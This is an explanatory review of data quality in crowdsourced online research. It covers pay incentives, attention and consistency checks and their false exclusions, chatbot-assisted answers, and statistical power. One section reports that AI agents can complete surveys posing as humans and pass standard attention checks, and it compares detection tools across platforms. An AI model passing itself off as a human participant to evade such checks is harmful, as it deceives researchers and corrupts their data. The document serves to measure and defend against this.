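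In *Can we turn shirkers into workers?* (2016), Berinsky, Margolis and Sances tested whether they could induce inattentive respondents to answer more carefully. Their inducements helped more people pass the attention checks, but answers to the other questions were just as noisy. A researcher who judged attention only by the pass rate would have excluded fewer people without getting better data.

Nearly all of this research predates widely available chatbots, which have made it much easier to produce a plausible answer without effort. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, have registered a trial that tests pay under these conditions. They plan to recruit about 3,000 Americans on Prolific, plus comparison samples from other platforms, for tasks that include summarising text and labelling data. The trial varies four things independently:

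- base pay, which is high or low;
- a performance bonus, which is absent, low or high;
- technical tools that discourage AI use, which are present or absent;
- a moral appeal combined with a financial penalty for using AI, which is also present or absent.

Base pay differs between listings, so it can affect who joins. Kuruvila and colleagues assign the other three factors to individuals inside the survey, so those factors can affect only what people do after joining. The researchers detect AI use by combining data on typing, mouse movements, and copying and pasting with text analysis and participants' own admissions. The registry entry, last updated on 28 May 2026, lists the trial as in development, with an end date of 31 December 2026, and includes no results.

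### A survey that paid $15 an hour

Huang and colleagues asked MTurk workers about their experience of the site and paid them decently, at $2.50 for about ten minutes, or $15 an hour. They still dropped 59 of the 207 responses (29%) as spam or incomplete. Two of the researchers read the compulsory written answers and removed responses that repeated another person's text, copied the question, gave a number where none made sense, or were incoherent.

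Some of the loss came from a risk that Huang and colleagues chose to take. They wanted to hear from workers whom researchers usually filter out, so they accepted anyone with an approval rate of at least 97% and 100 completed tasks, even though this could let in more spam. The 59 also include people who stopped partway, so 29% is not directly comparable with exclusion rates that count only people who completed a study. The survey found that $15 an hour was not enough to keep spam out, but because everyone received the same fee, it cannot show whether lower pay would have led to more.

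Workers had mixed views about pay. When asked what would make them put in more effort, 73% chose bonuses and 49% chose higher pay. But some said that very high pay attracts spammers and forces careful workers to hurry before others take all the tasks. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend paying around the minimum wage, which they put at $15 an hour, and not much more. This advice is based on what workers reported, since the survey did not test different rates. The rush is most likely when a researcher posts hundreds of small tasks that one person can do repeatedly. On Prolific, workers reserve a place before starting, so they have less reason to hurry during the task.

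### False claims of eligibility

Higher pay can give ineligible people more reason to lie on screening questions. If a study pays $5 for completion and 14 cents to people it screens out, an ineligible person gains $4.86 by lying. If it pays $10 for completion, they gain $9.86. They may then answer everything else attentively, so ordinary attention checks will not catch them.

When Wessling, Huber and Netzer screened for MTurk workers who ate at burger restaurants at least once a month, some people changed their answers to try to qualify. Of the 1,754 people who passed the three-question screener, 149 did so only after several attempts with different answers. Another 100 kept trying but never passed.

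The rarer the group a study recruits, the larger the share of false claims to membership is likely to be. Fowler and colleagues describe the experience of Burnette and colleagues, who wanted more than 2,000 transgender people for a study of eating disorder questionnaires. Of the 2,413 respondents who passed the attention checks and did not rush, 1,060 (44%) gave inconsistent answers about their gender identity. Some of these respondents may have been answering honestly, since a few standard questions can describe a person's gender poorly. The researchers could not tell which answers to trust, and abandoned the project.

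It is less certain that higher pay leads to more lying. *Creation of Reliable Relevance Judgments in Information Retrieval Systems Evaluation*, a review of crowdsourced judgements of search results, reports that higher pay attracts better-qualified workers but sometimes also unethical ones. Robertson and Yoon worried that their higher fees would tempt people abroad to claim they lived in the United States, so they used Amazon's location filter as well as asking workers where they lived. Neither measured how the number of false claims changes with the fee. Cutting the fee is unlikely to solve the problem, because MTurk workers misreported dice rolls even for small rewards in an experiment cited by Fowler and colleagues.

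People also give false personal details for reasons unrelated to getting into a study. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 52% of workers said they would answer questions about age untruthfully, and 42% said the same about gender. Many were worried about privacy. A researcher who compares these answers with the worker's profile may exclude someone who rated carefully.

### Tasks that people cannot do well at any price

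Some bad answers come from people who misunderstood the instructions. After disappointing results with higher pay, Crump and colleagues found that some participants thought the sorting rule changed during the task. They added a short quiz on the instructions and made people reread them until they answered every question correctly. Performance moved much closer to other researchers' laboratory results, and Crump and colleagues judged that the quiz had helped much more than higher pay. They had also changed the shapes used in the task, though earlier trials suggested that this mattered little.

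Rating tasks are particularly easy to misunderstand. Workers told Huang and colleagues that they often found it confusing to give subjective ratings or judge whether a text was positive or negative. When asked what would have helped with confusing questions, 69% wanted to know the question's purpose and 50% wanted more context. Two people asked which answer is "better" may reasonably disagree about whether that means more accurate or more pleasant to read, and paying them more does not clarify what the researcher meant.

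Long and dull tasks are a less clear-cut case. The Prolific experiment showed that money persuades people to put up with boredom, but a person who stays may still stop concentrating. Setting a minimum completion time can fail for the same reason. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 42% of workers said they filled the extra time with something else. But attention held up well in Andersen and Lau's long election simulation even at the lowest pay rate, perhaps because choosing what to read about candidates is more interesting than filling in a questionnaire.

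Higher pay also does not solve language and technical problems. It does not help a worker who struggles with English judge a subtle difference in tone. Ritchey and colleagues' participants had to install extra software before they could play the games, an obstacle for anyone whose device would not run it. In the 2026 study of chatbot delays, nearly all of the 69 exclusions were unrelated to carelessness, and most happened because the assistant responded too slowly.

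## How exclusion checks work and how often they are wrong

Researchers cannot observe attention, so every check relies on behavior that is more common among careless people than careful ones, such as answering very fast or missing an instruction. Some careless people don't behave this way and stay in the data, while some careful people do and are removed, which is a false exclusion. How often each error occurs depends on the check, how many checks the researcher combines, and how many careless people were in the original sample.

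### Questions with a required answer

The simplest check is an instructed item, such as "Choose strongly disagree for this item", placed among ordinary statements. Shamon and Berning explain that people only have to read such an item, without remembering or judging anything. But a random click on a five-point scale passes one time in five, and someone who ticks the same box throughout passes whenever the instruction asks for that box. In *More than just noise* (2026), 126 of 1,112 participants (11%) failed an item that told them to choose "Neutral", and 122 of the 126 had ticked "Agree" or "Strongly agree". The item caught people who agree with everything, but it would have missed anyone who chose the middle of the scale throughout.

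Some people read the instruction in an attention check and ignore it. *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions* (Silber, Roßmann and Gummer, 2022) draws on two web surveys and concludes that 61% of those who failed an instructed item seemed to have failed on purpose. Some respondents found such checks controlling or annoying, and more people passed when the researchers gave a reason for the check. Someone who ignores an instruction because it looks pointless may still answer the real questions honestly.

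Participants can also fail a check because of the software. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study on Prolific, asked people to set two sliders to exact positions. A few participants reported that the slider might have moved after they submitted, so the researchers accepted answers within two points of the target. They still excluded 66 of 493 people on this check. A second check, which is partly a test of memory, excluded another 52 for not recalling after the task how accurate the AI model had been. Together the two checks removed 24% of the sample, far more than simple checks usually remove on Prolific.

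Long-instruction traps hide an instruction in a paragraph above the question. For example, the question might ask for a favourite colour, while the paragraph tells people to choose red and green whatever they prefer. Prolific's *Failed attention checks* points out that real people skip text they do not seem to need, and that this does not make their other answers bad. It also warns that experienced survey takers may know how to pass without reading everything. When the polling company Morning Consult tested a trap that required two specific choices, more than half of respondents failed. Many of them picked only one of the two, so they had evidently read at least part of the instruction.

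Another kind of check uses a statement that should be false for everyone, such as "I was born on February 30th". Curran and Hauser (2019) had people talk through their answers to items like this and found that some gave valid reasons for the "wrong" answer. This happened much more often with some items than with others, and items that researchers had developed for the purpose worked better than improvised ones. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* cites the example "All my friends are aliens", which someone whose friends are all foreign nationals could truthfully agree with.

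Comprehension questions test whether people understood the task or the text, which is closer to what the researcher needs to know, but careful people misunderstand things too. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalysed an experiment in which people read ten tips for spotting false news and then answered three questions about them. About 82% got each question right, but only 66% got all three. Requiring all three correct answers would therefore exclude 34% of readers, nearly twice as many as requiring any one. A reader who missed the tip about misspelt web addresses could still have learned to compare several news sources.

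### Speed and repeated answers

Very fast answers are good evidence of carelessness if the cutoff is low enough. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* used 33,626 short questionnaires to look for the speed at which answers stop making sense. Students who felt anxious should generally have said that they did not feel relaxed. Only 44 questionnaires (0.13%) took a second or less per item, and in those the two answers were practically unrelated (correlation −0.04). The students answered the same questions repeatedly and could become fast without being careless, so a sensible cutoff for an unfamiliar questionnaire is probably higher. Two seconds per item is common.

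Researchers also set time limits a fixed number of standard deviations below the average, but these limits can be too low to exclude anyone. If a study takes 12 minutes on average with a standard deviation of five minutes, a limit three standard deviations below the average is minus three minutes. The slider study used two standard deviations, and no participant was fast enough to be excluded.

Some careless people give the same answer again and again, which is called straightlining. In the student questionnaires, anxiety and relaxation scores rose and fell together among people whose answers hardly varied, although the two are opposites. Such questionnaires made up only about 1% of the total. People can evade a check for straightlining by alternating between two neighbouring answers. The check can also wrongly flag honest people when every statement on a page points the same way, since a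 satisfied customer may agree with all of them.

In studies that compare AI answers side by side, even careful raters often choose the same side several times in a row. If a rater compares 20 pairs and the better answer is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the rater has a 46% chance of choosing the same side at least five times in a row. A streak of ten would happen only about 1% of the time, so it is much stronger evidence of carelessness.

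### Statements that contradict each other

Researchers can check whether answers are consistent by including pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". In a group of careful people, answers to the two statements correlate negatively. Kay (*Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, 2025) gave 27 such pairs to four groups in 2024: 100 people on Connect, 100 on Prolific, 400 MTurk workers recruited without filters, and 600 MTurk workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%.

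Every pair of opposite statements correlated negatively on Connect and Prolific, although a few of the correlations were too weak to be statistically significant. In both MTurk groups, 26 of the 27 pairs (96%) had a significant positive correlation. The correlation between "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert" was −0.85 on Connect and 0.32 among unfiltered MTurk workers. Random answers would have produced correlations near zero. Kay attributes the positive correlations to careless people, who tend to stay in one part of the scale, so one person agrees with both statements and another disagrees with both.

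Kay then applied three common checks to the MTurk data, excluding anyone who

- took less than two seconds per item;
- gave the same answer to more than half of the survey's items in a row; or
- failed at least two of four instructed items.

These rules removed 47% of the unfiltered group and 61% of the filtered one. Afterward, 18 of the 27 pairs still had a significant positive correlation in the unfiltered group, as did seven in the filtered group. The checks helped, lowering the extrovert–introvert correlation in the filtered group from 0.19 to −0.12, but that is still far from −0.85. Only one pair, about being a Democrat or a Republican, became significantly negative.

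Kay chose fairly lenient rules to match what an average researcher would do. Stricter rules would have removed more careless people. Kay takes the higher exclusion rate among workers with good records as a sign that many of them regularly answered carelessly and that researchers approved their work anyway.

Careful people can give seemingly contradictory answers to a pair of opposite statements for good reasons. Answers to "I have many pets" and "I have few pets" were almost unrelated on Connect and Prolific, probably because people without pets disagreed with both. Someone can like to play it safe and still find danger exciting. Kay dropped one pair because its two statements meant the same thing. A contradiction on one pair is weak evidence that a person answered carelessly, but answers to many pairs together are much stronger evidence. Across all the pairs, almost nobody on Connect or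 Prolific gave answers that correlated positively, compared with 48% of unfiltered and 43% of filtered MTurk workers.

### Written answers, devices and locations

A sensible written answer can justify keeping a participant whom an automatic check has flagged. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) kept ten flagged participants after a review found that they had all written sensible answers to the task. One had finished very fast, one had a low score on Google's bot detector reCAPTCHA, and eight had failed an attention check. The study recorded the failed checks as a variable in the analysis instead of excluding anyone for them.

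*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) excluded people who failed at least two of three attention checks, which removed 12 of 2,171. Excluding everyone who failed at least one would have removed 50. Of the 38 people who failed exactly one, 31 had written an explanation or a comment. Most careless workers would not write either, although doing so does not prove that someone read every question.

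Written answers can also reveal misunderstandings that ratings would not show. Kay asked participants whether they were a large language model, a check that an honest person who has never heard the term could easily fail. Among unfiltered MTurk workers, 37% answered "yes" and another 27% answered "English", apparently thinking the question asked which language they spoke. On Prolific, 3% said yes and 5% were unsure what a large language model was.

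Device and location checks mainly detect people who have several accounts or are not in the country they claim to live in. The Survey Data Quality Lab, a public dashboard that compares platforms, counts a response as suspect if it shares a device or IP address with another response, comes from outside the target country, or is one of five or more from the same coordinates. The dashboard builds on *Mission Possible* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026), which compared online participants with AI agents and with laboratory participants, and found high-quality data on only some platforms.

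None of these signals measures attention. Flatmates or students on a campus network can share an address, so two responses from the same address prove little. Large clusters are harder to explain this way. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same survey on two platforms and found that 41% of 49 MTurk workers had closely related addresses, compared with none of 50 people on Prolific.

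Knowledge questions can also test location. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and his colleagues showed pictures to MTurk workers with a history of bad data. When an object had different names in American and Indian English, such as "eggplant" and "brinjal", 96% of these workers gave the Indian name, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Litman's team also held video interviews with people whose answers looked automated and found real people, many with poor English. However, using the picture test to exclude individuals would also remove Indian immigrants who live in the United States.

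### How many careful people a rule excludes

Suppose 1,000 people complete a study and 20% of them are careless. An exclusion rule flags 70% of the careless people and 10% of the careful ones. It excludes 220 people, of whom 80 (36%) were careful. The remaining 780 still include 60 careless people.

When a sample has fewer careless participants, a larger share of the people the same rule excludes are careful participants flagged by mistake.

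| Out of 1,000 people | 20% careless | 5% careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careless people excluded | 140 | 35 |
| Careful people excluded | 80 | 95 |
| Share of excluded people who were careful | 36% | 73% |
| Careless people who remain | 60 of 780 (8%) | 15 of 870 (2%) |

A check that made sense on MTurk can therefore do more harm than good on a vetted panel. Researchers rarely know how many careful people a check flags, but the exclusion rate sets an upper limit. If only 3% of all participants fail a check, it cannot be wrongly flagging 10% of the careful ones. In the study of moral judgements, 12 of 2,171 people failed, so the check must have wrongly excluded well under 1% of careful participants, assuming most people were careful.

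Using several checks and excluding anyone who fails one wrongly excludes more careful people than a single check would. If a careful person has a 3% chance of failing each of five independent checks, the chance of passing all five is 0.97⁵, or 86%, so the researcher would exclude 14% of careful people. Requiring two failures before excluding anyone cuts this to less than 1%.

The more lenient rule also misses more careless people, but it is often still the better choice. If a careless person fails each check half the time, excluding anyone who fails a single check would remove 48 careless people from the sample with 50, along with 134 careful people. Requiring two failures would remove 41 careless people and only eight careful ones.

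This calculation assumes that failing one check does not make a careful person more likely to fail another. That won't hold for some careful people, such as those who refuse to follow any instructed item or whose phone cuts off part of every question. If failures cluster in this way, fewer than 14% of careful people fail at least one check, but those who do are more likely to fail two, so a rule that excludes people only after two failures protects them less.

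Berinsky, Margolis and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered surveys* that four checks are enough to identify inattentive people, and that two items in a grid of statements plus two multiple-choice questions work well. They used item response theory, which estimates how attentive each person is from all of that person's passes and failures, allowing for some questions being harder than others. The result supports using four checks to build a score, but not excluding everyone who fails any one of them.

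A survey experiment by Berinsky and colleagues used four attention checks. According to Nakamura and Imai's reanalysis, between 69% and 81% of participants passed each one. The correlation between any two checks was only 0.41 to 0.47. If all four had measured the same attentiveness perfectly, they would have passed and failed the same people. With a single check, the choice of question would have decided whether many participants were excluded.

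Nakamura and Imai propose a method that uses at least three checks to estimate what share of people were attentive and how an experiment affected them, without deciding who was careless. One experiment tested whether people were less willing to allow a Ku Klux Klan rally after reading a news article about public safety than after reading one about free speech. The safety article reduced support by 36 percentage points among all participants, 40 among those who passed all four checks, and, by the method's estimate, 48 among attentive people. The margins of error are too wide to say that the last two figures differ. The method assumes that, among equally attentive people, failing one check does not make failing another more likely, so it has the same weakness with people who refuse to follow instructed items.

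### AI agents that complete a whole survey

An AI agent can complete a survey without a person. The Association for Psychological Science reports that in 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an agent he had built could answer survey questions coherently and pass the standard checks. Passing those checks is therefore no longer good evidence that a participant is human. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, also concludes that agents can pass nearly all conventional checks, and adds that nobody has independently tested the platforms' defences against a determined attacker.

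Westwood's experiment does not show how many agents take part in real studies. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing a survey from a link is much easier than staying on a panel, where an agent would need a credible account and have to avoid suspicion across many studies. They also object that others cannot check the result because Westwood withheld his code. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

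Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) made the largest direct count of AI agents, in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They recruited 5,200 people in 13 samples from ten platforms and ran an automated test for agents, which flagged 11% to 16% of participants on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like the work of older scripts than of modern AI. Differences in quality between human participants on different types of platform mattered several times more than agents did.

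Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study, built the detection tool and employs two of the authors, so the company had a stake in this result. In a trial, the tool identified all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and cleared all 124 that people had completed. But the trial used only five agents, 25 times each, and an agent designed to avoid detection might do better. Westwood also objects that outside researchers cannot test the tool. The study recruited only people with high approval ratings, so less selective studies could attract more agents.

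*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. Across seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed the researchers' own tests. The rate was 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and about 40% on MTurk. Among people whom the researchers had verified in person as human, 2.4% failed.

The share of agents is probably lower than these failure rates. If people online fail as often as the verified people did, and every agent fails, a 6% failure rate means that just under 4% of participants were agents and that 23 of every 60 participants who failed were human. Careless people working at home could well fail more often than people tested in front of a researcher, which would lower the estimated share of agents further. On MTurk, however, humans failing at the verified rate would account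 for very little of the 40% failure rate.

### People who get help from a chatbot

Participants can also ask a chatbot for some of their answers. Researchers usually look for pasted text, but pasting alone is weak evidence of this. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, 31% of participants copied or pasted something at least once. The researchers therefore flagged participants only if they both copied a passage of the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. In the basic five-minute survey, this rule flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk.

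Other signals were less useful. Counting how often people left the survey page classified 80% of participants correctly, judged by Xu and Malkin's own rule. But a rule that flagged nobody would have been right 77% of the time, because only 46 of the 199 participants were suspects. Suspected AI users were not significantly faster than the others and, if anything, took longer, so a time limit would not have caught them. None of the Prolific participants admitted using AI. A comprehension question worked better than expected. The chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried all answered it correctly, but only 67% of suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of the others. Some people may use a chatbot for the writing and click through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

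In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) compared the number of keys people pressed with the length of their answers. About 9% of 928 Prolific participants submitted text they could not have typed. These participants scored better on the task than everyone else, so excluding low scorers would not have removed them. Keystroke records cannot distinguish AI text from text that the participant copied from another source or drafted in a separate document.

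The best evidence on how often participants use a chatbot comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly to find chats that took place during a study. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. An AI model read the overlapping chats and judged whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. In a sample of 100 submissions, its judgment matched a human's 88% of the time.

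Workers had used ChatGPT to help with 7,100 submissions, or 1%. Although 68% of the workers had done so at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or other bounded answers. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions they reviewed, including all 60 from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI. The approval rate for the other submissions was almost exactly the same, so approval rates are almost no use for identifying workers who use AI.

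The 1% could be too low because three-quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, whose records Sehgal and colleagues did not have. People with something to hide may also have been less willing to donate their chats. But the figure could also be too high, because the study included only regular ChatGPT users, who probably rely on AI more than the average Prolific worker.

### Why the estimates of AI use differ

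Two other estimates are much higher. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked 161 people on Prolific to summarise scientific abstracts, and a classifier judged about a third of the summaries to be AI-written (*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, 2025). Rilla and colleagues report that up to 45% of submissions in their laboratory's studies showed obvious signs of AI, such as remarks that no person would make about themselves (*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, 2025).

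| Study | What the researchers counted | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Agents, using Prolific's test | MTurk | 11–16% of participants |
| Gordon and colleagues | Agents, using Prolific's test | Nine other platforms | At most 1% of participants |
| Zhang and colleagues | People or agents failing AI tests | Seven platforms | 6–41% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin | Suspicious copying and pasting, or admitted AI use | Prolific | 8% of participants |
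| Xu and Malkin | Suspicious copying and pasting, or admitted AI use | MTurk | 84% of participants |
| Asher and colleagues | Text that the participant had not typed | Prolific | About 9% of participants |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summaries that a classifier judged AI-written | Prolific | About 33% of summaries |
| Rilla and colleagues | Obvious signs of AI in written answers | One laboratory's studies | Up to 45% of submissions |
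| Sehgal and colleagues | ChatGPT supplying part of an answer | Prolific | 1% of submissions |

Much of the disagreement disappears when agents are counted separately from people who use chatbots for help. Gordon and colleagues found very few agents outside MTurk, and that finding is compatible with a third of people using a chatbot to write a summary.

The type of task explains much of the remaining difference. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summaries because they are hard work for people and easy for AI. The 1% is an average over more than 127,000 studies, many of which gave people little reason to use a chatbot. In a second experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, asking people directly not to use AI and showing the text as an image cut estimated use from 28% to 16%.

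Detection methods also disagree. In that second experiment, only 11 of the 31 people whom the strictest test identified as AI users admitted it. Sehgal and colleagues could read the chats themselves, which is stronger evidence than a classifier's prediction, but they could see only ChatGPT chats. Some samples are also tiny. The 8% that Xu and Malkin found on Prolific was four people out of 50, and in a longer version of the same survey it was one out of 50.

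For an ordinary rating study on a vetted panel, 1% is probably the best starting estimate for the rate of AI help, and agents appear to be about as rare or rarer. AI help is probably more common in studies that ask for long written explanations. These figures could become outdated quickly. Andrew Gordon, who works at Prolific, told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

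AI help is especially hard to detect when the answer is only a rating. A worker who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on its choice leaves no text to analyse and pastes nothing. Sehgal and colleagues point out that Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers covers only open questions. They recommend that platforms also check ratings and choices, and look for suspicious patterns in each worker's record across many studies, because a small number of workers produce most of the AI-assisted submissions.

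## What careless answers and exclusions do to statistical power

Careless answers shrink the difference a study is trying to detect, and exclusions shrink the sample. Both lower statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. An exclusion rule raises power only if removing careless people increases it more than losing careful ones reduces it.

### The cost of keeping everyone

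Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people rate an AI answer more highly when it lists its sources. A random half of the N participants see the answer with sources, and the other half see it without them. The true difference between the two average ratings is D, and the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of σ. The estimated difference has a standard error of 2σ/√N. Power depends on the ratio of the true difference to this standard error, D√N/(2σ).

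Suppose a share c of the participants click at random. In the simplest case, their ratings vary as much as everyone else's but have the same average in both groups, because these participants never noticed the sources. The expected difference falls to (1 − c)D, while the standard error stays practically the same. The ratio of the two becomes (1 − c)D√N/(2σ), which is what an effective sample size of N(1 − c)² careful participants would have given.

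If 30% of 800 participants are careless, the effective sample is 49% of 800, or 392. Excluding all the careless participants and nobody else would leave 70% of 800, or 560. A careless participant therefore reduces power more than a missing one, because careless answers also dilute the difference being measured. If the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations, 800 careful participants would give 81% power. With 30% of them careless, power drops to 51%, and perfect exclusion would raise it only to 66%.

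These figures depend on how careless participants answer. The loss of power is larger if their answers are spread across the whole scale, which adds more noise, and smaller if they always choose the middle, which adds less.

### When an exclusion rule helps

Suppose a rule catches a share s of the careless people and wrongly removes a share f of the careful ones. The people left are

- careful: g = (1 − c)(1 − f), as a share of the original sample; and
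- careless: b = c(1 − s).

The sample now has N(g + b) people, and a share g/(g + b) of them are careful. The same formula as before gives an effective sample of N·g²/(g + b).

The table shows this calculation for two studies with 800 participants each. The first has many careless participants and a fairly accurate exclusion rule. The second has few careless participants, and its rule removes many careful ones.

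| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Careless participants (c) | 30% | 10% |
| Careless people the rule catches (s) | 80% | 50% |
| Careful people the rule removes (f) | 10% | 30% |
| Exclusion rate | 31% | 32% |
| People left | 504 careful, 48 careless | 504 careful, 40 careless |
| Effective sample if everyone stays | 0.49N = 392 | 0.81N = 648 |
| Effective sample after exclusion | 0.58N = 460 | 0.58N = 467 |
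| Power if everyone stays | 51% | 72% |
| Power after exclusion | 57% | 58% |

Readers cannot tell from the exclusion rate alone whether exclusion helped a study. Both researchers would report excluding about a third of their participants, and they would end up with almost identical samples. But exclusion helped the first study and damaged the second, which discarded 216 careful people to remove 40 careless ones.

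Comparing the two formulas shows that exclusion raises power only if (1 − f)² is larger than the share of people who remain, where f is the share of careful people the rule removes. When f is small, this means the overall exclusion rate must be more than about twice f. The first study needed to exclude more than 19% of participants and excluded 31%. The second would have needed to exclude more than 51%. Researchers rarely know f, but they can calculate how low it would have to be for their rule to raise power. For example, a rule that excludes 6% of participants raises power only if it keeps at least 97% of the careful ones.

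In the earlier example of five checks given to 1,000 people, 50 of them careless, keeping everyone gives an effective sample size of 903. Excluding anyone who fails a single check reduces it to 814, while excluding only those who fail at least two raises it to 933.

### How well the formula fits real experiments

People who fail attention checks often do not answer at random. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) examined 66 rounds of data collection from 2015 to 2019, with about 194,000 participants from opt-in panels. Each round tested an experimental effect that one of four laboratories had recently discovered. About 40% of participants failed the checks. If those participants had shown no effect, excluding them would have raised the average effect from 0.05 to about 0.08. It rose only to 0.06, because those who failed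 still showed an effect of 0.02.

The conclusions hardly changed either. With everyone included, 57 of the 66 effects were statistically significant. After exclusion the total was still 57, because two effects gained significance and two lost it. This is roughly what the trade-off between effect size and sample size predicts. An effect that is a fifth larger can be detected with about 31% fewer people, but the checks removed 40%, so exclusion could add little or no power.

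Of the checks used, questions about what the experiment had shown people best separated strong responders from weak ones, and simple instructed items did so less well. Traps hidden in long instructions did not separate the two groups, so excluding people who failed them only reduced the sample. However, all the checks came after the experiment, which can distort comparisons between people who pass and people who fail.

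Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021), in *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, used a similar formula to compare a university laboratory, Prolific and MTurk. They spent about $1,650 on each and had people play four short games for money. In two of the games, one option was better both for the player and for the two players' total earnings, so anyone who chose the other had probably misunderstood or not paid attention. On MTurk, 37% of people chose the worse option at least once, although all had passed a quiz on the instructions. The true share of inattentive people was higher because a random click is often right. Gupta and colleagues estimated it at 60% on MTurk, 19% on Prolific and 14% in the laboratory.

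| | People | Estimated inattentive | Effective sample, N(1 − c)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 74 | 14% | 55 |
| Prolific | 385 | 19% | 253 |
| MTurk | 548 | 60% | 88 |

By this measure, Prolific should have been by far the best place to detect an effect. But in the other two games, only the laboratory participants clearly cooperated more when there was less to gain from betraying a partner. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to online participants caring more about the other player's earnings, regardless of the temptation. The formula corrects for people who ignore the task, but not for differences between participant pools in how strongly attentive people respond. The data are also several years old, so they are weak evidence of how attentive participants on either platform were after 2021.

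### How many extra people to recruit

To match the power of 800 careful participants, a researcher must recruit 800 divided by the effective share of the sample. The first study in the worked example would need 1,391 people with its exclusion rule and 1,633 without it. The second would need 1,371 with its rule and 988 without it. If 5% of participants are careless, which is plausible for a vetted panel, a researcher can make up for the lost power by recruiting 11% more people and excluding nobody.

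A common shortcut is to keep recruiting until the desired number of people have passed the checks. In the first study, reaching 800 passes takes 1,159 people, but about 9% of those who pass are careless, which reduces the effective sample to 667. Later weighting to make the sample more representative lowers precision further.

Recruiting more people restores power and may make a result statistically significant, but the estimated effect stays too small, as Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023) point out in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*. With 30% careless participants, a true difference of 0.20 standard deviations will look like 0.14 however many people take part. This matters if someone uses the estimate to decide whether a change to a product is worth making, or to plan the next study.

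Researchers can correct the estimated effect by dividing it by the share of attentive people, provided that the experiment does not change inattentive people's answers on average. Nakamura and Imai's method does this, and it raised the Ku Klux Klan result from 36 to 48 percentage points, which implies that about 75% of people were attentive. But the correction cannot recover the lost power, and the 95% confidence interval widened from 27–45 points to 34–62.

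The correction also depends on how one measures the share of readers who absorbed the material, because it divides the effect by that share. In the false-news experiment, 66% of readers got all three questions right, but Nakamura and Imai estimate that 84% had absorbed the tips. Dividing by 66% instead of 84% makes the estimated effect 27% larger.

### Why more ratings per person do not replace lost people

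If a researcher loses a third of the participants, collecting more ratings from the rest helps less than it seems to, because ratings from the same person are not independent. Some people rate everything generously, and another ten ratings from them reveal little about anyone else.

Let B be the variance between people's average ratings, W the variance of one person's ratings around that person's own average, and k the number of ratings each person gives. In the two-group study, the variance of the estimated difference is 4(B + W/k)/N. More ratings per person reduce only the W/k term. If B and W are equal, 400 people giving 30 ratings each produce a variance 48% higher than 600 people giving 20 each, though both studies collect 12,000 ratings. Under the same assumption, 600 people giving two ratings each would produce the same variance as 400 people giving an unlimited number.

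Having every participant rate both versions keeps differences in how generously people rate from affecting the comparison, which usually increases power considerably. The number of people still matters, because some raters care about sources more than others. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024), which compares the same picture-naming experiment online and in a laboratory, similarly concludes that power in this type of design depends mostly on how much the effect varies between participants. Longer tasks may also make people more careless, in which case the extra ratings would help even less.

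### When careless answers create a correlation

Careless answers can hide real effects, but they can also create false correlations between two measures, because careless people may have unusual scores on both.

Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023), in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, showed this with 779 people in two online studies. In the first, 386 people from MTurk and Prolific answered questionnaires about their mental health, then played a fishing game in which they had to learn by trial and error which of three beaches was best. The questionnaires included statements that could not be true, such as having competed in the 1917 Olympics. Eighty-five people (22%) gave an impossible or very unlikely answer to at least one.

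Most people have few symptoms of mania, so careful participants averaged only 3.9 out of 21 on that questionnaire. The flagged participants averaged 10.2, almost exactly what random clicking would produce. Excluding them cut the share of the sample that reached the clinical threshold for mania from 13% to 4%, compared with about 5% in the general population.

Participants who answered carelessly also tended to do badly at the game. When the analysis included everyone, those who reported more symptoms of mania, depression or anxiety therefore seemed to be worse at learning. Researchers could easily have mistaken this for a real link between these symptoms and learning.

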